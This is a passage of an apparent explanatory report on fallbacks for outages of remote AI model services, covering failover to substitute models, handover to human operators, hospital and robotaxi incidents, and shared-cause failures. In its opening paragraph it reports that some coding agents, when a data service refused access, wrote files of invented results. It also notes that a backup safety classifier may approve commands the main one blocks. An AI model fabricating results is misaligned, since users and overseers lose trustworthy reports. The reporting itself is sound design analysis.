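Woo and colleagues built the better format into an inference engine and tested it on two public benchmarks. On one, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. On the other, it made no measurable difference. In a small coding test where a data service refused access, agents with the new format reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, Qwen3-8B reported the problem in 67% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 50%. In the rest, they wrote a file of invented results. The coding test had only six tasks per model and used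 models much weaker than the leading ones, so the exact figures won't carry over to a commercial agent.

The engine had to infer the type of error from its wording, and on the first benchmark it gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of explicit errors. A program given the exact type did 17 to 19 points better, so tools should report whether a fault is temporary or permanent. The guidance can also do harm, because it encourages a model to repeat a request after a temporary error, even though a payment that timed out may have gone through. Woo and colleagues advise giving this guidance only for actions that are read-only, idempotent or protected against duplicates.

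### A substitute nobody tested

The main objection to failover is that developers fit an agent's prompts, permissions and safeguards to one model, but during an outage the agent runs on another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tuned instructions for each of 11 models and tested them on the others, and accuracy fell by only 1.4% on average. But the variation around such averages matters more. Khraishi and colleagues found that switching models changed the success rate on an instruction-following test by anywhere from −8 to +13 points.

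A different model may also reject the request. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications replaced models that providers had shut down. Developers reported breakage in 63% of cases when replacing Anthropic's models, 29% for Google's and 19% for OpenAI's. Some new models refused settings that the old ones had accepted. In 14 of 180 replacements, the application failed silently, and one application identified every dog as a golden retriever. These developers were switching permanently, but an automatic failover can hit the same problems with nobody watching.

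Average scores are a poor guide to safeguards, which depend on how often a model does something rare and harmful. Suppose a shop lets its agent issue refunds because the main model approved only one in 1,000 fraudulent requests during testing. If the substitute approves one in 50 and the agent receives 400 fraudulent requests during an outage, it will approve about eight, while the main model would probably have approved none.

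Running the same model on a second host avoids much of this problem, though that host may apply different filters. Khraishi and colleagues suggest replaying old conversations through a possible substitute before relying on it. That should catch common problems, but a few hundred conversations may not include any serious fraud.

### Limiting what the substitute may do

Developers can give a substitute fewer permissions than the main model. The shop's substitute might issue refunds of up to $20 and leave larger ones for later, which caps the loss from eight bad refunds at $160. As with the fall alarm, a program outside the model has to enforce the limit.

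Read-only operation goes further, letting the substitute look up orders, draft replies and prepare payments but not send or change anything. A coding agent can work on a separate copy of the program. Read-only access can still cause harm if the substitute talks to customers, because it may tell one customer about another's order. Switching providers also sends data to another company, which a hospital's contracts may forbid for patient records.

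Pausing the task is best when the work can wait. A paused agent saves a checkpoint and checks the outside world again before it continues. Similarly, if a user has tied a scheduled job to a particular model and that model fails, Hermes lets the job fail instead of trying a substitute. Stopping halfway through a job can still do harm, so the substitute should be able to finish or undo the steps that the safety check has already approved.

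The model that checks safety can also have a backup. Hermes, for example, lets users name one for the model that classifies its commands before they run. This is a compromise between failing open and failing closed, but an untested backup may approve commands that the main model would block. It is safer to let the backup approve only actions on a short list and hold the rest.

### Returning to the main model

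When the main service recovers, its model can perform worse because it inherits the substitute's work. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *New Model, Old Habits* that models copy the habits they see in a conversation's history. When shopping online, Qwen3.5-27B normally checks its work and mentions the budget more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model.

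The best way to hand over depends on the direction of the switch. When the larger model took over from the smaller one, it scored an average of 23.7% with the full history and 29.9% with a summary. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, it scored 28.6% with the full history and 14.7% with a summary. Ganz and colleagues found a similar pattern in coding when they compared passing on the full record with passing on only the edited files.

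| Share of coding tasks solved | Claude (Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5) | GPT-5.6 (Sol and Luna) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model takes over, full record | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Weaker model takes over, files only | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Stronger model takes over, full record | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Stronger model takes over, files only | 72.4% | 79.7% |

Both studies suggest giving a weaker substitute the full record and keeping the substitute's own record short when the main model returns. The agent still needs its list of outside actions and their keys, which the surrounding program should store separately from the conversation.

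Sometimes it is better to discard the substitute's work. Among the Claude models, Opus solved 79.2% of the tasks when it started again, at an average cost of $0.90 including the discarded work, compared with 69.2% at $1.61 when it continued from Haiku's full record. But an agent can start again cleanly only if the substitute changed nothing outside its own files, which is another reason to keep a substitute read-only.

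## Handing over to a person

When work is too unusual for a rule and too risky for a substitute model, the system can hand it to a person. For example, an operator closes the tank's valve by hand, an accountant pays the urgent invoice, or a doctor reads an X-ray without the AI's marks on it.

The main argument for this fallback is that people can deal with situations that nobody wrote a rule for. Suppose the model service fails while contractors are repairing the pipe that drains the tank. The local rule opens and closes the inlet to keep the level at 60%, and it doesn't allow for an open pipe underneath. An operator who saw the contractors arrive would shut the inlet and ask the plant upstream to slow down. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, describes it as broadly accepted that safe healthcare depends on staff who adapt to disruption.

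People can also be held responsible for their decisions. A hospital can ask a doctor why she departed from a guideline, and a regulator can take away her licence. That gives her a reason to be careful and gives the patient someone to hold to account. But this only works if the person had a fair chance of getting the decision right. A driver who gets two seconds' warning before a crash takes the blame without having had real control.

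### What a handover needs

Someone has to be present to take over, which is harder to ensure after a company has automated the job. A company that relies on a remote model may leave one operator to watch several sites at night. The alarm has to reach that operator by a route that still works during the outage and stand out from other alarms.

The controller should also show the operator the tank's level, the last good setting, how long ago that setting arrived, and what the fallback is doing. Without this information, the operator may spend the first minutes working against the fallback, for example by opening a valve that the controller keeps closing.

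Then the operator needs enough practice to do the job and enough time to do it in. The time budget from the chemical tank gets longer when a person is part of it:

time to detect the failure + time to notice the alarm + time to reach the controls + time to understand the situation + time to act < time to harm

Suppose the tank is 60% full and could, at worst, reach its 90% limit in 20 minutes. The controller takes one minute to declare a failure and sound the alarm. The operator then takes two minutes to notice the alarm, ten to walk to the tank, three to work out what is wrong, and one to close the valve by hand. That totals 17 minutes, leaving three to spare. If a phone call delays the operator by five minutes, the tank passes its limit.

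If a tank will overflow in 40 seconds, an operator has too little time to help. In a fast process like this, an automatic fallback has to act first and leave the machine in a state where it can wait safely. A person can then decide what to do next without a deadline.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went out in much of the city. The robotaxi company Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped at the dark junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle of the junction, and other drivers had to swerve around them, Fortune reported.

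Waymo's driverless cars can ask a remote agent for advice when they are unsure, but the agent doesn't steer. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is the safest choice. On one Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. So many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

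The city's power supply failed, but no model service went down and the driving software kept working. The stoppage in Wuhan was different, because the cars there probably lost their link. This incident is still one of the clearest public tests of this fallback, because the cars handed decisions to people and there weren't enough people to make them.

Before Waymo published its account, several experts told Axios they suspected that the cars had instead been unable to reach the agents at all, because the blackout had also knocked out mobile networks. The backlog and lost connections could both have caused delays, since Waymo blames the backlog only "in some cases". But the company later told its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots in waves, which would have been difficult if most of them had lost their connection.

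Waymo paused the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Mayor Daniel Lurie said the city had heard of Waymos blocking emergency vehicles, and that he had phoned the company's chief executive and asked him to take the cars off the road immediately. The company did so. Lurie also said Waymo should have contacted the city sooner.

Waymo's main remedy was a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that the checks had worked in smaller power cuts. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and training for fire and police crews.

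The update moves part of the decision from a person back to a rule in the car. That seems sensible after 7,000 successful crossings. But Waymo doesn't say how often an agent's answer changed what the car would have done, and that figure would show how much the checks improved safety.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't help so many robotaxis at once. He said it should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

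His criticism applies to more than the dark traffic lights that Waymo's remedy deals with. An earthquake, a flood or a large crowd could also make hundreds of cars request help at once. In July 2026 Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for statewide rules on driverless cars in emergencies and at major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Stalled Waymos had added to gridlock at the city's Fourth of July celebrations. If the crowds caused the stalls, an update about power cuts would not have helped. Later that month, Pho (2026) reported in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

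### How a queue gets out of hand

A team of operators that copes easily on ordinary days can still be overwhelmed in an emergency. Suppose ten operators each answer one request a minute, and eight requests arrive in a typical minute. If the requests arrive at random, the average wait is about 12 seconds.

Then a blackout produces 400 requests within five minutes. The operators answer 50 in that time and need another 35 minutes to clear the remaining 350, even if no new requests come in. The average wait is 17.5 minutes. These figures are invented, but the table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

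| Situation | Waiting after five minutes | Further time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Ten operators, 400 requests | 350 | 35 minutes |
| Twenty operators, 400 requests | 300 | 15 minutes |
| Ten operators, 200 requests | 150 | 15 minutes |
| Ten operators, 400 requests, two minutes per answer | 375 | 75 minutes |
| Ten operators, 400 requests, then the usual eight a minute | 350 | 175 minutes |

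Halving the requests clears the queue as fast as doubling the staff and costs much less, which supports Waymo's decision to have its cars send requests less often. The last row supports Koopman's advice to suspend service early. If cars keep picking up passengers and driving into the blackout, their new requests use up most of the operators' time, and the backlog takes almost three hours to clear.

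Waymo has far more than ten agents. Its *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) says that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Pooling agents from many cities helps in a local emergency, because most of the fleet is elsewhere and needs little help. If all 70 were free and took a minute per answer, they could answer 350 of the 400 requests in the first five minutes. If each answer took five minutes, they would answer only 70 in that time, and the rest would take another 24 minutes. Not all 70 would be free, though, because the total includes a team that responds to collisions.

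The order in which operators answer requests also matters, because an answer does not help a car that is stuck behind another one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Suppose the 400 cars stand in 50 groups of eight, with the front car blocking the rest. Ten operators who answer the 50 front cars first can get every group moving in about five minutes, although some of the cars behind may then need their own answers. Operators who take requests in order of arrival will give many of their early answers to cars that are still blocked. Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause worse delays than the shortage of staff alone.

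Smith also questions whether a car that depends on people in this way counts as level 4, which requires it to reach a safe stop without help. If it pauses in an active lane while it waits for advice, in a way a human driver would not, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label.

A Senate inquiry examined remote assistance at seven American companies. In the resulting report, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a safety driver. Markey then asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

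Software agents can overwhelm people in the same way. Suppose the model that screens an agent's actions goes down and the agent asks an employee to approve each action instead. If the agent proposes 60 actions an hour and a careful check takes three minutes, the employee can check only 20, and the backlog grows by 40 every hour. The employee will probably speed up, but approving each action in ten seconds is close to failing open, and the employee gets the blame for mistakes. It is better to send the person only the few actions that are both urgent and important, and hold the rest until the screening model returns.

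A company may also have fewer people available after it automates. Suppose a help desk had 20 people who each answered 50 emails a day. A remote model takes over most of the work, and the company keeps four people for the difficult cases. When the model service fails, 1,000 emails a day still arrive and the four can answer 200. After a two-day outage, 1,600 emails are waiting. The company can't rely on those four as its fallback unless it decides which 200 emails matter most.

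### Hospitals without their computers

Hospitals have to hand work back to people whenever their computers fail, and most research on handovers at this scale is about ordinary software.

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Researchers led by a team at the University of California San Diego scanned hospitals' internet-connected services before, during and after the failure. Of the 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34%) lost contact with at least one service, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that 239 of the 1,098 disrupted services were patient-facing.

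The study measures how much else the staff may lose at the same moment as an AI tool. A doctor who loses only the AI tool still has the patient's records, the laboratory results and the phone, but one who also loses the records has to take over with much less information. The study tells us little about AI tools directly, since CrowdStrike's product isn't a model service. A scan can also detect that a service stopped responding, but not whether a patient came to harm or how the staff managed.

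*Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes how an intensive care unit at King's College Hospital, London, coped when its records system failed without warning for eight hours. The unit had prepared a backup chart that staff could open on any networked computer, or print from designated machines if the whole network failed. The plan worked in the end, but the network was failing only in patches, so staff took a long time to establish whether the network or the main server was at fault, which delayed the switch to paper. The night shift took over during the outage, and key facts about patients were lost in the handover.

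Copying prescriptions onto paper also took a lot of time and led to mistakes. *A review of prescribing & administration errors* (Mehta, Sloss and colleagues, 2019), a second report from the same hospital, compared the paper drug charts of 47 patients with their electronic prescriptions after an unplanned outage. It found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy warning, even though pharmacists had double-checked 68% of the charts. Most of the errors were prescribing errors, such as a wrong dose frequency or a drug left out or entered twice.

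Those error counts would apply to an AI system that holds the working record, such as a patient's medication schedule, but not to a tool that only gives advice, because nobody has to copy prescriptions when such a tool fails. The trouble with diagnosis and shift changes applies to both. Chu and colleagues found that incidents at the big model providers fall mostly in Californian office hours, which run from late afternoon until after midnight in Britain. A British hospital that relies on one of these services should therefore expect some outages to overlap with the evening change of shift.

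Staff often cope better than the formal plan would suggest. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, interviewed staff at an English hospital that lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks. The hospital recorded no harm to patients. It had written guidance for the outage, but staff relied mostly on improvised workarounds. This is good evidence that people can adapt, but it doesn't prove that they did so safely, because the staff disagreed strongly about whether a major incident could have happened, and a hospital without its usual systems may miss some harm.

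Advance notice makes a handover easier. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that announced a 90-minute shutdown for 2 a.m. Staff used a stand-in program during the shutdown and issued only 22 prescriptions. A provider can give such notice before retiring a model or doing planned maintenance, but not before a crash.

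### Reading X-rays with and without AI

An experiment at the university hospital in Leipzig is much closer to an AI outage, because doctors worked with an AI tool one day and without it the next. Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, studied 667 children X-rayed for suspected fractures outside normal hours. Junior surgeons read the images first. Senior radiologists reviewed every image the following day and called children back when the first reading was wrong.

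The radiologists corrected 8.6% of the readings without AI (35 of 405) and 5.7% with AI (15 of 262). The corrections changed a child's treatment in eight cases without AI and one case with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the study was too small to be conclusive. Its results are consistent with anything from almost two thirds fewer corrections with AI to about a fifth more.

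If the difference in corrections is real, working without AI would add roughly one correction every four nights, since about eight eligible children came in per night. Most of those corrections wouldn't change the treatment, so handing over to the doctors is a good fallback for this tool.

The conditions were unusually favourable, though. The doctors regularly worked without the AI, so they stayed in practice, and the senior radiologists caught mistakes within a day. A small clinic that sends its images to a remote model because it has no radiologist lacks both advantages.

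The study also had real outages. The AI ran on a server inside the hospital, but it was still unavailable on about 16 study days because of failed hard drives, accidental shutdowns and firewall problems. Running a model locally removes the dependence on a provider but makes the hospital's own technicians responsible for keeping the model running.

### Losing the skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic argument against relying on people as a backup in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job that they can, and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so a once-expert operator may be out of practice by then. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that even motivated people can't watch for long when almost nothing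 happens. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Her point applies even more strongly to a remote model. Suppose a doctor performs 300 examinations a year with a tool that is available 99.5% of the time. Outages would affect one or two of them, which is far too little practice to maintain a skill, and a more reliable service would provide even less.

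Researchers have tested this in colonoscopy, where a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and an AI tool marks possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

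A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI. It compared the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. The detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The review also lists other possible causes of the drop, such as seasonal changes or a different mix of patients.

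The Hospitalist reported that once the centres had the AI tool, they randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. This makes it less likely that doctors saved the AI for harder patients. Detection rates fell more in centres that had started with higher rates, which surprised the researchers. Some of that may be chance, since a centre that happens to have three unusually good months will tend to have a lower rate in the next three.

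A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

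| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better, and two stayed about the same.

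The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the last phase. The Polish doctors were still using it for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. Doctors in an outage are in the same situation as the Polish doctors, since they were using AI until it failed and will probably have it back soon. If skill recovers over the first few dozen unassisted examinations, the Norwegian average would hide the early drop that matters in an outage.

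The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

Other studies are more reassuring, but they also have weaknesses. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after they started using it. Doctors often improve over three years anyway, which could have masked a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later examinations, perhaps because the AI taught them where to look, but the study covered only six doctors.

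Some experienced people probably get somewhat worse at a task soon after they start sharing it with an AI tool, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. None of these studies ran for ten years, so we don't know whether a doctor who had used the tool that long would lose much more skill. The doctors had also learned the task, a visual one, before the tool arrived. People who never learn the work without AI could be much less prepared for an outage. Bainbridge worried about this too, because she thought the automated systems of her day relied on operators who had learned to run the process by hand.

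The simplest way to keep a skill is to keep using it, as the doctors in Leipzig did on their days without AI. This does some harm when the AI makes people better at their work. Suppose a less experienced doctor does 300 colonoscopies a year and leaves the AI off for one in ten. If the Norwegian difference of 7.6 points holds, the doctor will miss larger polyps in about two more patients a year than with the AI on. A hospital could avoid most of that harm by having a second doctor watch those examinations. The AI made no clear difference for the experienced doctors in Norway, so they could practise without it and do their patients little or no harm.

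## Whether the backup fails along with the service

Supporters of failover to a second provider usually assume that an outage at one company doesn't make an outage at the other more likely. Supporters of local fallbacks doubt this, because rival providers may rent machines in the same building or reach their customers through the same network company. A system with two providers might lack a model for less than an hour a year if their outages are independent, but for several hours if they aren't.

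### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose two model services are each available 99% of the time, so each is down for 87.6 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at the same time for 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the year, or about 53 minutes.

A common-cause failure is one event that disables both a component and its backup. Engineers often measure the risk with the beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures that have such a shared cause. Nuclear engineers introduced it in the 1970s. IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, includes a scoring method for estimating β from questions such as how far apart two devices are, how much their designs differ and how well trained the maintenance staff are. If *u* is the share of time that each service is down, then

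share of time both are down = β × *u* + ((1 − β) × *u*)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap. If β is 5%, meaning one failure in 20 has a shared cause, shared failures take out both services for 4.4 hours a year and chance overlaps add 47 minutes. The total is about 5.2 hours, about six times what it would be with no shared causes.

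| β | Both down per year, each 99% available | Both down per year, each 99.9% available |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 1.7 hours | 6 minutes |
| 5% | 5.2 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10% | 9.5 hours | 53 minutes |
| 20% | 18.1 hours | 1.8 hours |

The formula assumes that shared failures last as long as others. They may well last longer, since a power cut at a data centre is harder to reverse than a bad setting.

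A third provider adds little if the shared cause affects it too. With β at 5%, adding one removes nearly all of the 47 minutes of downtime from independent failures but none of the 4.4 hours from the shared cause.

Local fallbacks look much better in this calculation. Suppose a small on-device model is down 2% of the time, twice as often as a second provider. If its failures are independent of the main provider's, both are down for 1% × 2% of the year, or 1.8 hours, compared with 5.2 hours for two providers. The local model could be down for about three weeks a year before the two options had equal combined downtime.

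There can still be a good case for failover if the two providers don't fail independently. Even if β, the share of failures that hit both providers, is 20%, a second provider cuts the time without a model from 87.6 hours a year to about 18, and its model can probably do work that a small local one can't.

### Private faults and shared ones

Many outages come from faults that could hardly spread to a rival. On 4 March 2026, an internal scheduling system at OpenAI carried out a large batch of queued actions at once, which reduced the capacity available to several models for about 30 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). In another incident, OpenAI changed a setting that didn't match the version of a program already in use, which broke logins. Nearly all of the severe incidents in Ranganathan and colleagues' results hit a single endpoint, which is consistent with this.

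Other outages start at a supplier. OpenAI (2026) traced almost seven hours of disruption on 23 July 2026 to an infrastructure provider's failed network maintenance, which cut traffic into and out of one region. Any other company using the same equipment could have been disrupted too.

β is the share of failures that also disable the backup. If infrastructure causes 20 to 27% of severe incidents, as the two Microsoft studies found, and one in five of those would also disable a rival provider, β is roughly 4 to 5%. The one-in-five figure is a guess, and no provider has published the real one.

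### 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok had overlapping outages. Walker called it unusual for all three to go down at once. The times below are in UTC and come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

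| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later and a resolved notice at 16:55 | A "routing error" |

Claude and Grok had problems at the same time for 2 hours and 46 minutes, although some requests probably still got through. If two services are each available 99% of the time and fail independently, they should be down together for only about 53 minutes a year, less than a third as long. Claude, Grok and OpenAI's services all had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes. OpenAI reported problems with ChatGPT and Codex but not its API, so a program that switched from Claude to OpenAI's API may have kept working.

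Three explanations are possible: shared infrastructure, traffic moving from one provider to the next, and coincidence.

Shared infrastructure probably explains why Claude and Grok went down together. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners" and that Anthropic had signed a deal earlier in the year to lease computing power from it. The research group Epoch AI lists two SpaceXAI sites in Memphis. Its *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May to use all of the first, and its *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the software company Cursor as users of the second.

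The cause of the Memphis outage came out the following week. Citing The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*, 杨 reported in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式* that construction work had accidentally disrupted a power line. 杨 also wrote that, according to SpaceX, the outage affected Anthropic, Google and other customers. SpaceX had built the Memphis sites very fast and with much less backup equipment than other large cloud companies use, so a single fault could stop a whole cluster. Its new managers are adding backup power and cooling.

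Anthropic has not named an outside supplier. Its errors began seven minutes before Grok's, which counts slightly against the Memphis explanation, but start times on status pages are often approximate. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's notices, shows that the company had found the cause by 13:41, but the last models recovered two and a half hours later. That delay could mean Anthropic was waiting for power at someone else's building, or that it had a hard-to-fix fault of its own.

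No such evidence ties ChatGPT to Memphis. The news site Mathrubhumi called Microsoft's Azure cloud a leading suspect because of the timing and the user complaints. But CircleID noted that when the news site Ars Technica checked, Azure, Amazon and Cloudflare (which carries traffic for many websites) had reported no major incidents.

Traffic could also have moved from Claude to ChatGPT and overloaded it, as a user on X suggested during the outage. ChatGPT's trouble began 80 minutes after Claude's, which is consistent with that explanation. Suppose two services each carry 100 units of traffic and can handle 120. If one fails and a quarter of its traffic moves to the other, the second service gets 125 units and starts failing too. Automatic failover makes the surge more sudden, because thousands of circuit breakers may open within the same minute. OpenAI blamed routing rather than overload, although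 a surge can expose a routing fault.

This would be a cascade rather than a common-cause failure, because the first outage causes the second. Two providers with no suppliers in common could still fail this way, so a customer would need to reserve capacity at the second provider in advance.

Once Memphis accounts for the Claude and Grok outages, only ChatGPT's has to be a coincidence, which is more likely than it sounds. If OpenAI has a one-hour incident every five days, in line with Chu and colleagues' figures, the chance that one overlaps a given three-hour outage elsewhere is (3 + 1) ÷ 120, or about 3%. If all the incidents fell within a 40-hour working week in California, the chance for an outage in those hours would be about 14%. Claude's outage ran from 6:23 to 9:16 on a Thursday morning in California, so the right figure is probably between the two.

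ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini had also all had trouble on the afternoon of 20 April 2026, LADbible reported. This earlier overlap doesn't settle whether the outages share a cause, because repeated overlaps could mean that shared causes are common or that coincidences are. Some apparent overlaps may not be real, because many rest on user complaints. Complaints about Gemini also rose on 3 September, but Google never reported an outage, as Schoon (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*.

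The published evidence therefore supports a shared cause for two of the three services. It is still unclear whether ChatGPT failed by coincidence or because of traffic from Claude.

### One empty record at Amazon

The outage that left Eight Sleep's beds stuck on 20 October 2025 is much better documented. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) traces it to a naming record for DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's own services rely on. The record tells other programs which addresses to use to reach the database.

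Amazon automates these records. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new list of addresses, and three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the latest list into force. The copies run in three separate groups of data centres so that the work continues if one fails. The fault needed an unlucky sequence:

1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
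2. A second Enactor put a much newer list into force and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new list with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old list, which left the database's main record with no addresses at all.

The deletion also left the system in a state in which no Enactor could update the record, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Duplicating a program protects against a broken machine but not against bugs in the program. All three Enactors ran the same flawed software, and the flaw only showed when two of them interfered with each other.

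From 2:48 a.m. Eastern time, programs in Amazon's Virginia region couldn't open new connections to the database. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers uses the database to check on each one every few minutes, so Amazon couldn't start new virtual servers for customers. Sign-ins to its management website failed for about an hour and a half, and some customers couldn't sign in outside the region either. One of Amazon's data-analysis services had login failures in every region because it looked up its users through Virginia.

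Customers couldn't open a support case for almost three hours. Amazon's support desk had switched to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account details was sending it invalid answers. Amazon had designed the desk to bypass that system only if requests to it failed, so the desk turned away legitimate customers.

Engineers restored the naming record at 5:25 a.m., after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption continued until 5:20 p.m. In the meantime, the servers' registrations with the managing software had expired. When the database came back, that software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually had to limit new work and restart the machines.

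New servers could start again by 8:28 a.m., but a backlog of network settings left some without a working connection. Those servers then failed health checks, and automatic failover took good capacity out of service along with the bad. Engineers turned off that failover at 12:36 p.m. and removed the last limits on new servers at 4:50 p.m.

Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy all day, so a company with a spare model already running could have used it, provided that the spare didn't need the database. A company that had planned to start a substitute model on new servers in that region would have waited for hours. Customers could still reach copies of their data in other regions, though the copies fell behind the originals.

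OpenAI's outage of 23 July 2026 had a similar second phase. Service first recovered at 11:16 a.m. Pacific time, but the infrastructure provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then disrupted it again until 2:26 p.m. A fallback should therefore cover the restart as well as the repair, and the restart may take several times longer.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier fault in the same database, in September 2015, that also affected other services in the same part of Amazon's cloud.

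### Shared parts that are easy to miss

A company that has contracts with two model providers may still run its own software, including the switch between them, in one cloud region. If that region fails, neither provider receives a request. The tank's maker could avoid this by putting the switch in the controller.

A service and its backup may also depend on the same network company. A fault at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 disrupted ChatGPT and reportedly Claude for several hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Cloudflare handles traffic for about 20% of websites, so customers could lose access to two unrelated models that were both still running. Cloudflare (2025) added that its debugging tools slowed responses further by using a lot of processing power. A factory has the same problem on a smaller scale if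 one cable carries its requests to both providers.

Login services can fail even when the model is working. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI lost a copy of a database behind its internal identity service during cloud maintenance, and some ChatGPT users couldn't load their conversations (OpenAI, 2026). A customer's software often keeps the secret keys for all its providers in one online vault. If the vault is down when the software restarts, the software can't reach any of those providers.

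Many companies manage failover with a gateway that passes every model request to one provider or another, so access to all the providers depends on the gateway. If it is available 99.9% of the time, it is down for 8.8 hours a year, more than the 5.2 hours that two providers would be down together in the earlier example. Running several copies of the gateway helps with hardware faults, but one bad update can disable them all, as happened to hospital computers in the CrowdStrike failure. A safer design lets each program call one provider directly when the gateway doesn't answer.

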